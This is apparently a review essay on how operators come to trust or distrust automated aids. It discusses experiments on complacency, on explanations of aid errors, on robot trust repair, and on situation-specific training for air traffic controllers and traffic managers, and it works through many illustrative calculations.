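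Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) distinguish elementary from systemic automation failures. In an elementary failure, a component of the automation, such as its control logic or power supply, breaks down. In a systemic failure, the situation disrupts something the automation depends on, as when a sensor feeds it false data. They argue that researchers have concentrated almost exclusively on elementary failures. Systemic failures are more likely to have identifiable causes and to recur in the same circumstances, so a briefing is most likely to help with them.

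This criticism changes what we can conclude from some well-known results. In the replication in Vincenzi's volume, abnormal readings occurred at random, and participants had no cue to which of them the system would fail to correct. Participants could have been told how often it failed, but not under what conditions, because there were none. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, but hours of practice with random failures teach people little except the failure rate. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence about practice in which failures follow a pattern, and even weaker evidence about explicit instruction.

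But a pattern in the failures isn't enough by itself. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, reliability depended on which display the participant was looking at. It would be hard to devise a more obvious condition, yet participants still spread their attention evenly. So the randomness of the failures can't be the only reason that people in these experiments fail to direct their attention well.

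Many experiments are also artificial because they include far more failures than operators would meet at work. The constant high group in Toronto faced 24 failures in two hours. Merlo and colleagues (2000) found that people often do badly at catching an aid's first failure and then improve. An experiment with dozens of failures therefore mostly tests people who have already seen the aid fail, whereas an operator with a nearly perfect aid may work for months before the first failure.

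By their tenth failure, uninformed participants also have some reason to be on guard, so the benefit of a warning may have shrunk. The benefit should be easiest to see at the first failure, but only a handful of experiments have tested people on a single failure. A practical reason is that each participant then provides only one result, caught or missed. With 40 people in each of two groups, even a difference between 50% and 70% detection would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

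### Looking without noticing

Two experiments from 1997 cast doubt on the assumption, made so far, that an operator who looks in time will catch the failure. Duley and colleagues, and separately Singh and colleagues, moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid having it in view. Merritt and colleagues report that this didn't eliminate complacency in either experiment, and conclude that the problem lies in attention as well as in where people look. A participant can have a gauge near the middle of her visual field while thinking only about the joystick.

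Gaze may still matter. Merritt and colleagues also cite Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), who found that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process.

Redirecting people's gaze can help only with failures that they would not otherwise have looked at in time. Suppose an operator looks at half of the failures in time and notices 80% of those, so she catches 40% of all failures. If a briefing leads her to look at every failure in time, she will catch 80%. But if she notices only 40% of the failures she looks at, the same briefing will raise her detection rate from 20% to only 40%. Her eye movements would show the same improvement in both cases.

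A briefing might also improve noticing. An operator who expects a failure has a reason to read the gauge rather than glance at it, and if she knows the cause of the failure, she may know which readings to compare. This could partly explain the results of Bagheri and Jamieson's second study. To test this, an experimenter would need to compare informed and uninformed participants on only the failures that both had looked at in time.

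Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment by May and colleagues (1993) in which people caught more failures as the automation became less reliable. But even at low reliability, which gives people reason to be alert, they did worse than people who performed the task manually. Making operators expect failures may therefore improve their performance without raising it to the manual level.

### Guidance during the task

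A designer can have the display direct operators' attention as they work instead of briefing them beforehand. Operators then don't have to remember when the aid is likely to fail, but they depend on a second piece of automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined this dependence in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and another, with a higher degree of automation, took over more of the decision. Participants were worse at detecting a failure of the second aid if the highlighting had failed too. The paper suggests that they had relied too heavily on the highlighting to show them where to look.

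Providing both forms of help could therefore be useful when only the more advanced one fails and harmful when both fail together. Whether they fail together depends on what they have in common. If the highlighting and the conflict detector both assume that aircraft will follow their flight plans, an aircraft that leaves its route may cause both to fail. A controller who knows only that the detector is weak in this situation might use the highlighting as a check, even though it would not provide one. It would help to tell her which of her aids fail under the same conditions.

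In the US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators performed four sessions on a version of the task battery that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had used, but with adaptive automation that took over tasks according to a model of the aviator's workload. The display was transparent in two sessions, showing the automation's state and its reasons for acting, and opaque in the other two, showing neither. The experimenters also varied whether the aviators could choose to hand over a task or the system forced them to.

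Transparent displays were expected to reduce the aviators' workload but increased it (p = 0.002). With these displays, the aviators also managed multiple tasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well. On measures of situational awareness, they understood the current situation and anticipated its development better with the opaque displays. Transparency alone did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098), although a modest effect could easily have gone undetected with only 24 participants.

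Letting the aviators decide whether to hand over a task had more favourable effects. They matched their reliance to the automation better and spent less time watching tasks it was already handling. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handover, and the worst was a transparent display with forced handover. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default, with explanations available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

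The study's findings differ from the general trend in earlier work. Reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), Sargent and colleagues (2023) and Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) indicate that transparency can improve situational awareness and the use of automation, including recovery when it fails. One possible reason is that the aviators already had several tasks competing for their visual attention, and the explanations gave them more to read. Explanations may help operators consider a recommendation but hinder them when they are also trying to fly.

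The transparent displays also explained what the automation was doing and why it was taking over. The results show that truthful information about automation can draw attention away from the system it describes. They do not show that a warning about when the automation is likely to be wrong would fail, because such a warning is different from these explanations. A warning given before the flight takes up no space on the screen and needs no reading at a busy moment, but the aviator has to remember the condition and recognise it without help.

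## Experiments on trust after operators see the aid err

An operator who catches an aid's error can treat it as an isolated slip, as a sign that the aid is weak in that kind of situation, or as a reason to stop using the aid. The three experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues with slides of Fort Sill are a standard source for the claims that people abandon good aids after seeing them err and that an explanation can prevent this.

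### The contrast detector

The students saw about 200 slides, each for roughly three-quarters of a second. About half showed a camouflaged soldier. For each slide, the student decided whether a soldier was there, and an aid that the experimenters called a "contrast detector" gave its own answer. Later the student had to choose whether to earn rewards for her own correct answers or for the detector's.

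This choice measured reliance. A student who wants the larger reward should choose the detector if it makes fewer errors than she does (a superior aid) and herself if it makes more (an inferior aid). But she makes one choice for the whole set, so she can't use the detector's answers for open grass and her own for woodland. The choice therefore tests whether she can tell a good detector from a bad one, but not whether she can tell a detector's right answers from its wrong ones.

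Students who had not yet worked with the detector considered it trustworthy and reliable. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a later review that summarises these experiments, reports that this initial trust led to misuse when the detector was worse than the students' own judgement. The review also reports that students' trust fell once they gained experience with the detector, and that they tended towards disuse even when it outperformed them.

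One possible reason people think a superior aid inferior after watching it work is that they judge it against their own answers. Suppose a student is right on 160 of 200 slides and the detector on 180, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 52 slides, with the detector right on 36 and the student on 16. If nobody tells her the correct answers and she relies on her own, she will count all 52 disagreements as errors by the detector and put its reliability at 74%. She has no comparable way to discover her own 40 errors. The more soldiers the detector finds that she overlooks, the more false alarms she will think it has made.

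Feedback about the totals removes this illusion. According to the same review, disuse disappeared when students received continuous feedback comparing the detector's performance with their own, even if they never saw its individual answers. In the invented case, the student would see that she had made 40 errors and the detector 20, and she would have no memory of a slide on which it had missed a soldier in plain view.

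Hiding the answers has little use outside the laboratory, because an analyst who can't see the detector's answer for a slide can't use it for that slide. A running total helped the students because their task required only a comparison of totals, but it doesn't show an analyst where the errors are. Still, the result suggests that people have trouble weighing individual errors against an aid's overall record, so operators may not learn how good an aid is by working with it.

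In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

Some people who reject a superior aid know that it is superior. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) distinguish appraisal errors, in which an operator misjudges whether she or the aid performs better, from intent errors, in which she judges this correctly but chooses the worse option anyway. Feedback on the operator's and the aid's total performance addresses appraisal errors. Such feedback may not change the mind of an operator who likes doing the job herself or dislikes losing to a machine, and there is no obvious reason why learning what confuses the aid would change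 it either.

### Errors do not always lead to disuse

An earlier experiment with the same kind of slides had a different result. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides of Fort Sill, some with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse whatever the aid's reliability, with a probability of 0.27 against 0.13.

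These figures are probabilities, and a reliable aid creates far more opportunities for disuse than for misuse. If students agreed with 27% of the aid's wrong answers and rejected 13% of its right ones, a 90% reliable aid would produce about 6 cases of misuse and 26 of disuse over 226 slides. A 60% reliable aid would produce about 24 cases of misuse and 18 of disuse. An investigator could therefore describe the same students as too trusting or too distrustful, depending on whether she reported rates or counts. Some apparent misuse must also be coincidence, because a student who ignored the aid would still make some of the same errors.

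The more important difference may be the kind of decision. A person could easily accept an aid's answer on one slide, which takes little commitment, but refuse to choose the aid for a whole set, because that means declaring it better than oneself.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) reports a field-like experiment in which a robot guided people to a room before a staged fire emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, though half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. People in a smoky corridor have few alternatives and little time, unlike people choosing between two sets of answers at a desk. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that operators need reassurance after every error.

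### What the explanation said

In their third study, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the detector would sometimes make mistakes. They explained that it would report a soldier when it found a form that looked human, and that other things, such as the shading of a tree, can look human too.

Students given this explanation trusted the detector more and chose it more often. This helped students with a superior detector, because errors would otherwise have led many of them to reject an aid that could have earned them a larger reward. But the explanation raised reliance on inferior detectors just as much, which was bad for those students because they would have done better on their own.

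Summaries of the paper often give the benefit more weight than the harm. Suppose students get 80% of slides right, a superior detector 90% and an inferior one 60%, and that an explanation raises the share of students who choose the detector from 30% to 60% in both groups. The explanation then raises the average score from 83% to 86% among students with the superior detector and lowers it from 74% to 68% among those with the inferior one. With equal numbers in each group, it does more harm than good. The gains and losses would cancel out if superior detectors were twice as common as inferior ones.

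An organisation that knows its aid outperforms its staff might still want to use such an explanation. The explanation would make staff more willing to follow the aid without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad, which is acceptable when following is the right policy. But the organisation could get the same benefit more honestly by telling staff how accurate they and the aid each are. That information would also discourage them from following an inferior aid.

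The text about shading had little chance of improving discrimination. It contained no information about how often the detector erred, and students with good and bad detectors received the same explanation, so it did not help them choose between the detector and themselves. It did describe a circumstance they could recognise on individual slides, but they could not use this because the reward depended on a single choice for all the slides. Even with a choice on every slide, three-quarters of a second would have left little time to check whether a dark shape was a man or a shadow.

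The text also explains only the detector's false alarms and not its misses, even though half of the slides contained a soldier it could miss. To make a detector superior or inferior, the experimenters would have needed to set the number of errors. If they did this without choosing which slides the errors fell on, the false alarms may not have matched the slides with deceptive shading. In that case, students who looked for the pattern would not have found it.

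The third study is strong evidence about giving operators a plausible reason for errors that they can't act on, but weak evidence about teaching operators when the aid fails. In a better test, the aid's errors would follow the stated pattern, and students would decide on each slide whether to rely on the aid.

Suppose 80 of 200 slides contain shading that looks human, and half of those 80 also contain a soldier. The detector finds 39 of the 40 soldiers on these slides but also raises 16 false alarms, so only 71% of its 55 alarms are right. A student who knows about shading could examine those 55 slides herself. If she is right on 80% of them, she gets 44 right, compared with 39 if she accepts every alarm. If she also mistakes shading for soldiers and is right on only 70%, the advantage disappears. The explanation might therefore be useful to students in this version of the task, and an experimenter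 could see whether they used it.

### Telling people about one type of error

People who learn about an aid's weaknesses may trust it more simply because they know more about it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants used an automated target recognition system they had never used before. Those who learned its false alarm rate trusted it more than those who didn't, and by the same amount whether the rate was high or low.

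Equal trust in the two versions of the system was reasonable if trust meant trust in the system as a whole. The versions had the same overall reliability and sensitivity and differed only in their balance of false alarms and misses. In that sense, the result differs from the uncritical trust that students showed after reading about shading, despite the resemblance.

Trust in each kind of answer should have differed. Suppose there are 100 scenes with a target and 100 without. One system raises 25 false alarms and misses 5 targets, while the other raises 5 false alarms and misses 25. Each is right in 170 of the 200 scenes. When the first system reports a target, it is right 79% of the time, and when it reports none, it is right 94% of the time. For the second system, these figures are reversed. An operator who understood the information would double-check the first system when it reports a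 target and the second when it reports none. Her overall trust rating would not show whether she understood this, so experiments on such information need to ask about trust in each kind of answer separately, or record how people respond to each.

### Why easy errors hurt most

Operators react differently to different errors. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) examined one reason in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. In their first experiment, participants looked for targets with an aid that missed some of them. One group's aid missed targets on trials that were easy for people, while another group's missed them on difficult trials. In the second experiment, the aid either missed targets or gave false alarms, and it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones.

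In both experiments, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. They also lowered their criterion for reporting a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

Ignoring the aid does harm on difficult trials, because people need its help there. Suppose a participant working alone is right on 98% of easy trials and 60% of difficult ones, while the aid is right on 85% and 80%, respectively. She loses nothing by ignoring the aid on easy trials. But if its errors there lead her to ignore it on difficult trials too, she gets 20 fewer right in every 100 difficult trials than if she had followed it.

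*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* provides weaker support from a different task. When the aid failed to recognise an image, people's trust fell marginally more if they had got the answer right by themselves. The effect may have been small because there were only two images to choose between. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so the trials people got right alone must include some they did not find easy. A bad final outcome had a clearer effect on trust, and people partly forgave errors that did no damage.

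Losing trust in an aid after it misses an easy target can be rational. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that her detector is sound rather than defective. She expects a sound detector to miss 1% of easy targets and 20% of difficult ones, and a defective one to miss 20% of easy targets and 40% of difficult ones. Her confidence that the detector is sound should fall to 82% if she sees it miss a difficult target, and to 31% if she sees it miss an easy one.

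An operator may mistakenly assume that what is easy for her is easy for the detector. People often make this assumption about each other, and it usually works. For example, we would doubt an accountant who couldn't add. But it can fail badly for machines. A soldier standing still in the open may be obvious to a person who recognises the outline of a rifle, but invisible to a detector that measures only contrast.

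The right kind of explanation corrects this assumption. If the operator knows that the detector can't register a figure that matches its background, she might expect even a sound detector to miss half of such targets, and a defective one to miss 60%. After seeing it miss one, she should be 88% sure that it is sound, almost as sure as before. She has also learned to trust her own eyes when she sees a soldier who matches the background.

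But this only works if the explanation fits the error. The text about shading doesn't explain why a detector would miss a man in plain view, so an operator who had read it would have as much reason to suspect the detector after such a miss as one who hadn't. An explanation that seems to cover every error is just as bad. If she thinks *any* error could be due to shading, she won't take errors as evidence that the detector is defective, and she will keep trusting it however often it fails. This may be part of what happened to students with inferior detectors in the third study.

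A designer could guard against this by telling operators how often the stated cause should produce errors, such as about 15 false alarms in 200 slides. An operator who recognises 30 false alarms in the first 100 slides then knows that something else is wrong. Operators would excuse the expected errors and be more suspicious of any others.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson recommend telling operators about an aid's functional limits so that they can judge where the aid is more accurate than they are and where it is less accurate. Their two experiments support the reasoning behind this advice but did not test whether telling operators helps. The experiments compared the effects of seeing easy and difficult errors, and did not compare people who had been told about the limits with people who had not.

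People may also need to be told, more simply, that the aid can be bad at things they find easy and still be good at things they find hard. An operator could apply this without knowing anything about contrast, by relying on herself when the answer is plain to her and turning to the aid when it isn't. The advice fails if the aid is also worse than she is on difficult cases, so somebody has to check that first.

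In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had participants classify familiar and unfamiliar things with the help of an AI whose accuracy varied. Participants couldn't easily check its answers about the unfamiliar things, so they judged those answers by its accuracy on the familiar ones. This is sensible if an aid's accuracy on one is related to its accuracy on the other. If it isn't, people will still extend their trust to the cases they can't check, and nothing they see will correct them.

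### Explaining an error after it has happened

Most research on explanations after a failure involves robots and software agents. It is usually called trust repair, a term from the study of human relationships, and it compares explanations with apologies, denials and promises. These experiments test ways to regain trust, a narrower aim than helping people rely on an aid when they should.

In *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams* (Kox, Kerstholt, Hueting and colleagues, 2021), participants carried out a mission in an environment like a first-person shooter game. An artificial teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy, then gave an explanation, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust fell after the failure and recovered significantly only if the teammate had expressed regret. It recovered most when the teammate also gave an explanation.

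This result is discouraging if the aim is to give operators information. Trust did not recover without an expression of regret, which contains no information about where the agent will fail next, and an explanation alone was not enough. Participants appear to have responded to the agent as a teammate who had let them down. A conflict detector that shows its results on a screen may not prompt this response, and an apology from it could seem absurd. The importance of regret may therefore depend on how much the aid resembles a colleague.

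An explanation by itself sometimes helped in an experiment by Correia, Guerra, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018), *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust*. Participants solved a tangram puzzle with a social robot that had a technical failure. The robot either justified the failure or ignored it, and the failure either spoiled the shared task or did not. Participants found a faulty robot less trustworthy. Justifying the failure reduced this loss of trust when the consequences were mild but not when they were serious.

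This fits the finding in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that people partly forgive an error that does no damage. It also limits what we can expect from explanations in dangerous work. A controller whose tool missed a conflict between two airliners is unlikely to feel better about it on learning that the cause was an out-of-date flight plan, and perhaps she shouldn't, if the same error could happen again. She could still use the information to watch for aircraft with out-of-date plans. Correia and colleagues measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, so they didn't test whether an explanation that fails to restore trust can still be useful in this way.

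Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested whether a robot could repair trust after repeated errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, participants worked with a robot that repeatedly picked the wrong box. After each error it apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up working about equally well, and denials worked worst.

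The robot's explanation only acknowledged that the box had the wrong serial number. It gave no reason for the error and didn't help participants predict the next one. An explanation such as "I confuse 3 and 8 when the label is dirty" would have let them check the dirty labels and leave the clean ones to the robot. The experiment shows that describing an error does about as much for trust as an apology or a promise, but we can't infer from it how well explaining when the robot fails would work.

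Full recovery of trust would not necessarily be desirable either. If the robot is no more accurate after three wrong boxes than before, partial recovery might be about right or still too much. We can't tell which without comparing participants' trust with the robot's accuracy.

In an experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, the AI was equally accurate whichever message followed its errors, so the differences in trust came from the messages. An announcement that the model had been updated raised trust above its initial level. Apologies were the next most effective, followed by promises and then by no message at all. Denials again did worst.

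A notice of an update is closest to an explanation, since it suggests that someone has fixed a fault. It can be very useful if it is true and specific, because an operator who learns that a new version handles dirty labels correctly should stop checking them. But a vague notice gives her reason to forget the old weaknesses when they may still be there. In this experiment, a notice was enough to raise people's trust above its level before they saw any errors.

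*Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. A robot made a mistake and later asked participants to trust it again. An apology, a promise or additional reasons to trust the robot could each restore trust if the robot gave them when it made this request, but not if it gave them immediately after the mistake.

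People may have forgotten the earlier message, or no longer thought it relevant, by the time they had to decide. If so, the same should apply to messages about failure conditions. An operator who learns at 9 o'clock why the tool missed a conflict may not think of it when a similar pair of aircraft appears at 11, and a short reminder then might help more than a full explanation straight after the error. Another possibility is that a message is simply more persuasive when it accompanies a request. That would give an organisation that wants better decisions a reason to be cautious about using such messages.

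### Recovery of trust and better decisions

Trust often recovers without any message, as people see the aid get more cases right. If an experimenter measures trust right after an error and again 20 trials later, it will probably have risen even if the aid gave no message. A comparison group that receives no message is therefore important, because the effect of an explanation is the extra recovery beyond what that group shows.

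*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. The paper notes that this agrees with earlier experiments in which failures were rare. Participants saw two failures in 50 trials in Lee and Moray (1992), and one or two failures among 20 successes in Manzey and colleagues (2012).

A reasonable operator's trust in a mostly reliable aid would also fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, so this pattern alone does not show a bias against machines that explanations should correct. Suppose she keeps a running estimate of the aid's reliability, moving it a small fraction of the way towards 100% after each success and towards 0% after each failure. If her estimate is 95%, a failure moves it 19 times as far as a success. If it is 75%, a failure moves it three times as far. The large drops and small gains balance over time,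 and her estimate stays close to the truth. Whether people overreact to failures therefore depends on how large the drops are relative to the gains, given how often the aid fails.

For the same reason, an explanation that reduces the drop in trust after an error doesn't always help the operator. If it shrinks every drop but leaves the gains in trust unchanged, she will end up overestimating the aid's reliability. It helps her more if it leads her to trust the aid less only under the condition that caused the error.

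Experiments on trust repair seldom test whether an explanation improves decisions, because they typically stage a few failures and ask for a single trust rating. Kox and colleagues also recorded whether participants took the agent's advice, which is closer to reliance than a rating is. But a test of decisions also needs later cases in which the aid is wrong. If the aid works perfectly after its one failure, the most forgiving participants will make the best decisions, and an apology will look as useful as a correct account of the fault.

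In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a robot advised participants about danger in the buildings ahead during a simulated reconnaissance mission. Trust and team performance both improved when the robot also gave an automatically generated explanation of its decisions. The explanations came with each recommendation, so participants could use them to judge the current advice without having to remember the reason for an old error and work out whether it applied.

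The experiments on trust repair differ from this one in several ways, including the task, the robot and the number of decisions, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the content of the explanations alone. It makes sense, though, that people would make better decisions with information about the present case than with an account of a past one.

### Before the error or after it

Operators can use an explanation given before the first error only if they believe it and remember it. At that point they have not seen the aid fail, and most think highly of it. An explanation given after an error comes with a vivid example, which should make it easier to understand and harder to dismiss. But it comes too late for the first error, and it requires someone to have diagnosed that error correctly.

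The order may also change how people interpret the error. If an instructor warns that a tool is weak off route and it then fails there, the failure confirms the warning. The same explanation may sound like an excuse if operators first hear it after the failure.

Some evidence suggests that an advance warning reduces the trust operators lose when an aid errs. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human-Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) reports an experiment in which an artificial teammate gave advice during a simulated house search, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. Halfway through the task, its advice was wrong. Among civilians, trust fell less if the wrong advice had come with a statement of uncertainty, and it recovered more if the agent then apologised. Neither effect appeared among military participants, though both groups trusted the agent more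 when it communicated uncertainty.

Telling operators that one piece of advice is uncertain is different from telling them when the aid fails, so this result supports advance instruction only indirectly. It is also unclear who will benefit. Soldiers may have stronger habits about when to follow advice, or may judge a teammate by its results regardless of what it says, so training for professionals can't assume that they will respond as students and other civilians do.

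None of these experiments compared later decisions by operators who were told about a failure condition before the first error with those of operators who were told about it afterwards. An explanation before the work begins could help operators catch the first error, and one afterwards could keep them from drawing the wrong lesson from it. In practice, operators can have both. An instructor can describe the condition in advance, and operators can receive a short message after a failure about whether that condition caused it. If it did not, they need to know that too, because the list of conditions they were given is incomplete.

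## Training experiments in simulated professional tasks

The invented controller and her conflict detector are based on an experiment with real controllers. Masalonis had air traffic controllers use a tool to look for conflicts in a real-time simulation. The tool was less reliable in free flight, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned this in a small amount of training. The other group did not get this training.

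In free flight, the trained controllers appropriately trusted the tool less than the untrained ones did, but the groups did not differ in overall performance. The trained controllers detected more of the real conflicts but also reported more that did not exist.

Masalonis calls this a bias shift. In signal detection terms, the trained controllers needed less evidence before they reported a conflict, but they don't seem to have become better at telling conflicts from safe pairs. The signal is a conflict between two aircraft, not an error by the tool. Suppose an untrained controller judges 100 pairs of aircraft, half of them in conflict. She reports 35 of the 50 conflicts and 5 of the 50 safe pairs. A trained controller reports 40 of the conflicts and 8 of the safe pairs. Both have a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.8, and they judge 80 and 82 pairs correctly. The trained controller has a lower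 criterion, so she finds more conflicts but also makes more false reports.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common conflicts are. In the example, the trained controller finds five more conflicts and makes only three more false reports. If 2 of the 100 pairs were in conflict, the same change would add about 29 false reports for each extra conflict found. A controller might accept even that, since a missed conflict can kill people, but each false report takes up her time and may send an aircraft on a detour.

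Accuracy may have failed to improve because controllers, like the tool, have trouble predicting aircraft that leave their flight plans, so they had little to use instead of its predictions.

The trained controllers were also more willing in general to accept the tool's judgments without question, according to a new questionnaire about how they used information. Masalonis considered this mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right. It may be compatible with their lower trust in free flight, since an operator who knows where an aid is weak has less need to check it elsewhere. But students who read about shading in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues relied on their detector more whether it was good or bad, so the controllers' training may likewise have increased their reliance regardless of the tool's accuracy. Only separate measurements for normal traffic and free flight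 could distinguish these explanations.

Trust was correlated with unquestioning acceptance only among the untrained controllers. Perhaps the trained controllers had a rule to follow and relied less on how they felt about the tool. This interpretation is tentative, because a correlation can be significant in one group but not the other even when the groups barely differ.

### Rerouting aircraft around storms

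Fourteen years later, Masalonis worked on a second test of situation-specific training, this time for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) studied a simplified version of a traffic manager's job, which includes finding new routes for flights when storms close the planned ones. The 16 participants were volunteers from the FAA's technical centre with no experience with traffic management tools. Six worked at the centre's human factors laboratory, and the experimenters put three of them in each group.

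In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to reroute five flights. A storm had closed each flight's original route, which left six to choose from. Clicking on a route revealed four numbers after a three-second wait: the severity of the weather (*W*), the number of aircraft forecast in the participant's own airspace (*O*) and in the neighbouring centre's airspace (*N*), and the delay in minutes (*D*). The route's score was

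8.1(70 − *W*) + 14(20 − *O*) + 9(20 − *N*) + 7.4(20 − *D*).

A route with a weather value of 10, six aircraft in the participant's own airspace, five in the neighbour's and a delay of three minutes scores 943. A second route has fewer aircraft (three and four) and saves two minutes, but its weather value is 25, and it scores 909. The first route is better, although busier and slower. Few people could see this at a glance, so participants had reason to want help.

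Participants were also short of time. Waiting for the numbers on all six routes for all five flights would have used 90 of the 240 seconds allowed, and anyone who ran over lost at least 500 points. At the same time, they had to report sectors that turned red on a traffic forecast and sort incoming messages. Each of these tasks required four responses in low-workload scenarios and ten in high-workload ones.

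In eight of the ten scenarios, a recommendation tool marked either one route or three and showed their numbers at once. When the tool was reliable and marked one route, it chose the best route for four flights and the second best for the fifth. When it was unreliable, it never marked the best route, but its failures were mild, since a single recommendation was still the second or third best of the six.

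All participants learned that the quality of the recommendations would vary from scenario to scenario. Half of them then saw three more slides, which explained that the tool used one of two algorithms. Its developers had supposedly built Algorithm X with dispatchers from United Airlines and staff at the centres that handled the airline's eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver. They had built Algorithm Y with JetBlue dispatchers and staff who handled westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Each algorithm did better with the preferences of the people who had helped to develop it. The practical lesson fits in four cells:

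| | Eastbound flights | Westbound flights |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | Reliable | Unreliable |
| Algorithm Y | Unreliable | Reliable |

Trained participants kept a printed summary for reference. Everyone could see the direction of traffic and the name of the algorithm before a scenario began, but the untrained group did not know how these related to the tool's reliability. They could not easily work out the pattern, because the tool did well in some scenarios and badly in others with each algorithm and in each direction. The experiment thus compared people who knew when the tool would be unreliable with people who knew only that it sometimes would be.

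Woroch and colleagues deliberately left percentages out of the slides. They cite an experiment by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants matched probabilities, agreeing with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, and performed worse as a result.

### What the training changed

The benefit of training depended on workload (F(1,14) = 13.29, p = 0.003). Under low workload, the trained and untrained groups scored about the same (t(14) = 0.39, p = 0.70). Under high workload, the trained group scored higher (t(14) = 2.99, p = 0.010), which corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations with eight people in each group. But average scores for five flights lay between about 4,000 and 4,300 in both groups and at both workloads, so training raised the average score by less than 10%.

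Woroch and colleagues attribute the pattern to the time available. With only eight side tasks in four minutes, participants could compare routes themselves and recover from a poor recommendation. With 20 tasks, they often had to take what the tool offered, and those who knew when it was good could make better use of the few checks they had time for. In support of this explanation, scores were lowest when workload was high and the tool was unreliable, and an unreliable tool lowered scores less when workload was low (F(1,14) = 7.24, p = 0.018).

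Both groups performed the side tasks with over 90% accuracy, and neither was faster overall, so the trained group did not get its higher scores by neglecting those tasks.

Ratings of the tool also differed in the way that theory predicts. On a ten-point scale, trained participants rated its performance 4.03 in unreliable scenarios and 7.19 in reliable ones, while untrained participants rated it 4.75 and 5.46. The trained group also reported relying on the tool more when it was reliable, while the untrained group reported about the same reliance either way. But participants gave these ratings before they saw the correct answers for the scenario, so a trained participant could have produced the same ratings by repeating what her reference card said.

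The ratings given after the last scenario are less reassuring. The trained group rated the tool's performance at 7.13 and the untrained group at 5.00 (p = 0.010), yet the trained group's ratings after individual scenarios averaged only 5.6, against 5.1 for the untrained group. Trained participants seem to have rated the tool more generously in retrospect than while using it. They may have been rating how useful it was to someone who knew its limits, which would be fair, or they may simply have come to like a tool they understood. They also said they were more likely to use its suggestions (6.56 against 4.81, p = 0.043).

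### How far to trust the result

Sixteen people are very few for a comparison between groups. With eight in each, a difference has to exceed about 1.07 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look large. The 95% interval around the difference of 1.5 standard deviations runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.6. If the true benefit were a still useful half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 15% of the time. Because the sample is so small, the result under low workload doesn't show that training is useless there.

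The experimenters also tested many effects at once. An analysis with four factors has 15 possible effects. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 54%. A strict correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0033, which the interaction between training and workload would just meet. The comparison under high workload (p = 0.010) would not meet it on its own.

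The extra slides seem unlikely to have made people more motivated or attentive, because the groups scored almost the same in the two scenarios without recommendations (p = 0.94). If training had raised their effort in general, it should have helped there as well.

It is harder to tell which part of the training helped, because the slides gave participants both a failure condition (this algorithm is poor for that direction) and a failure cause (its developers had consulted people who handled other flights). Separating the two effects would require a third group that saw only the four cells and a fourth that heard only how the developers had built the algorithms. Knowing the cause might make an arbitrary-looking rule easier to remember, but participants had the rule on a card in front of them. They also didn't need the cause to work out new cases, since the card covered every combination they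 would meet. Knowing the condition probably accounted for most of the benefit in this experiment, though knowing the cause might help more with a tool whose failures are more varied.

The card and the advance notice also made the training easy to use. A participant read two labels and looked up how good the tool would be for the next four minutes. Operators at work may have to notice for themselves that a condition has changed while they are busy with something else. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of instruction when recognising the condition takes almost no effort.

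### Hearing about failures and meeting them

The participants in both air traffic experiments learned about failures from an instructor, but operators can also learn by experiencing some in practice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared these two ways of learning. They had 24 engineering students supervise the simulated life support system of a spacecraft, which kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits. When something broke, an aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. The students also had two side tasks.

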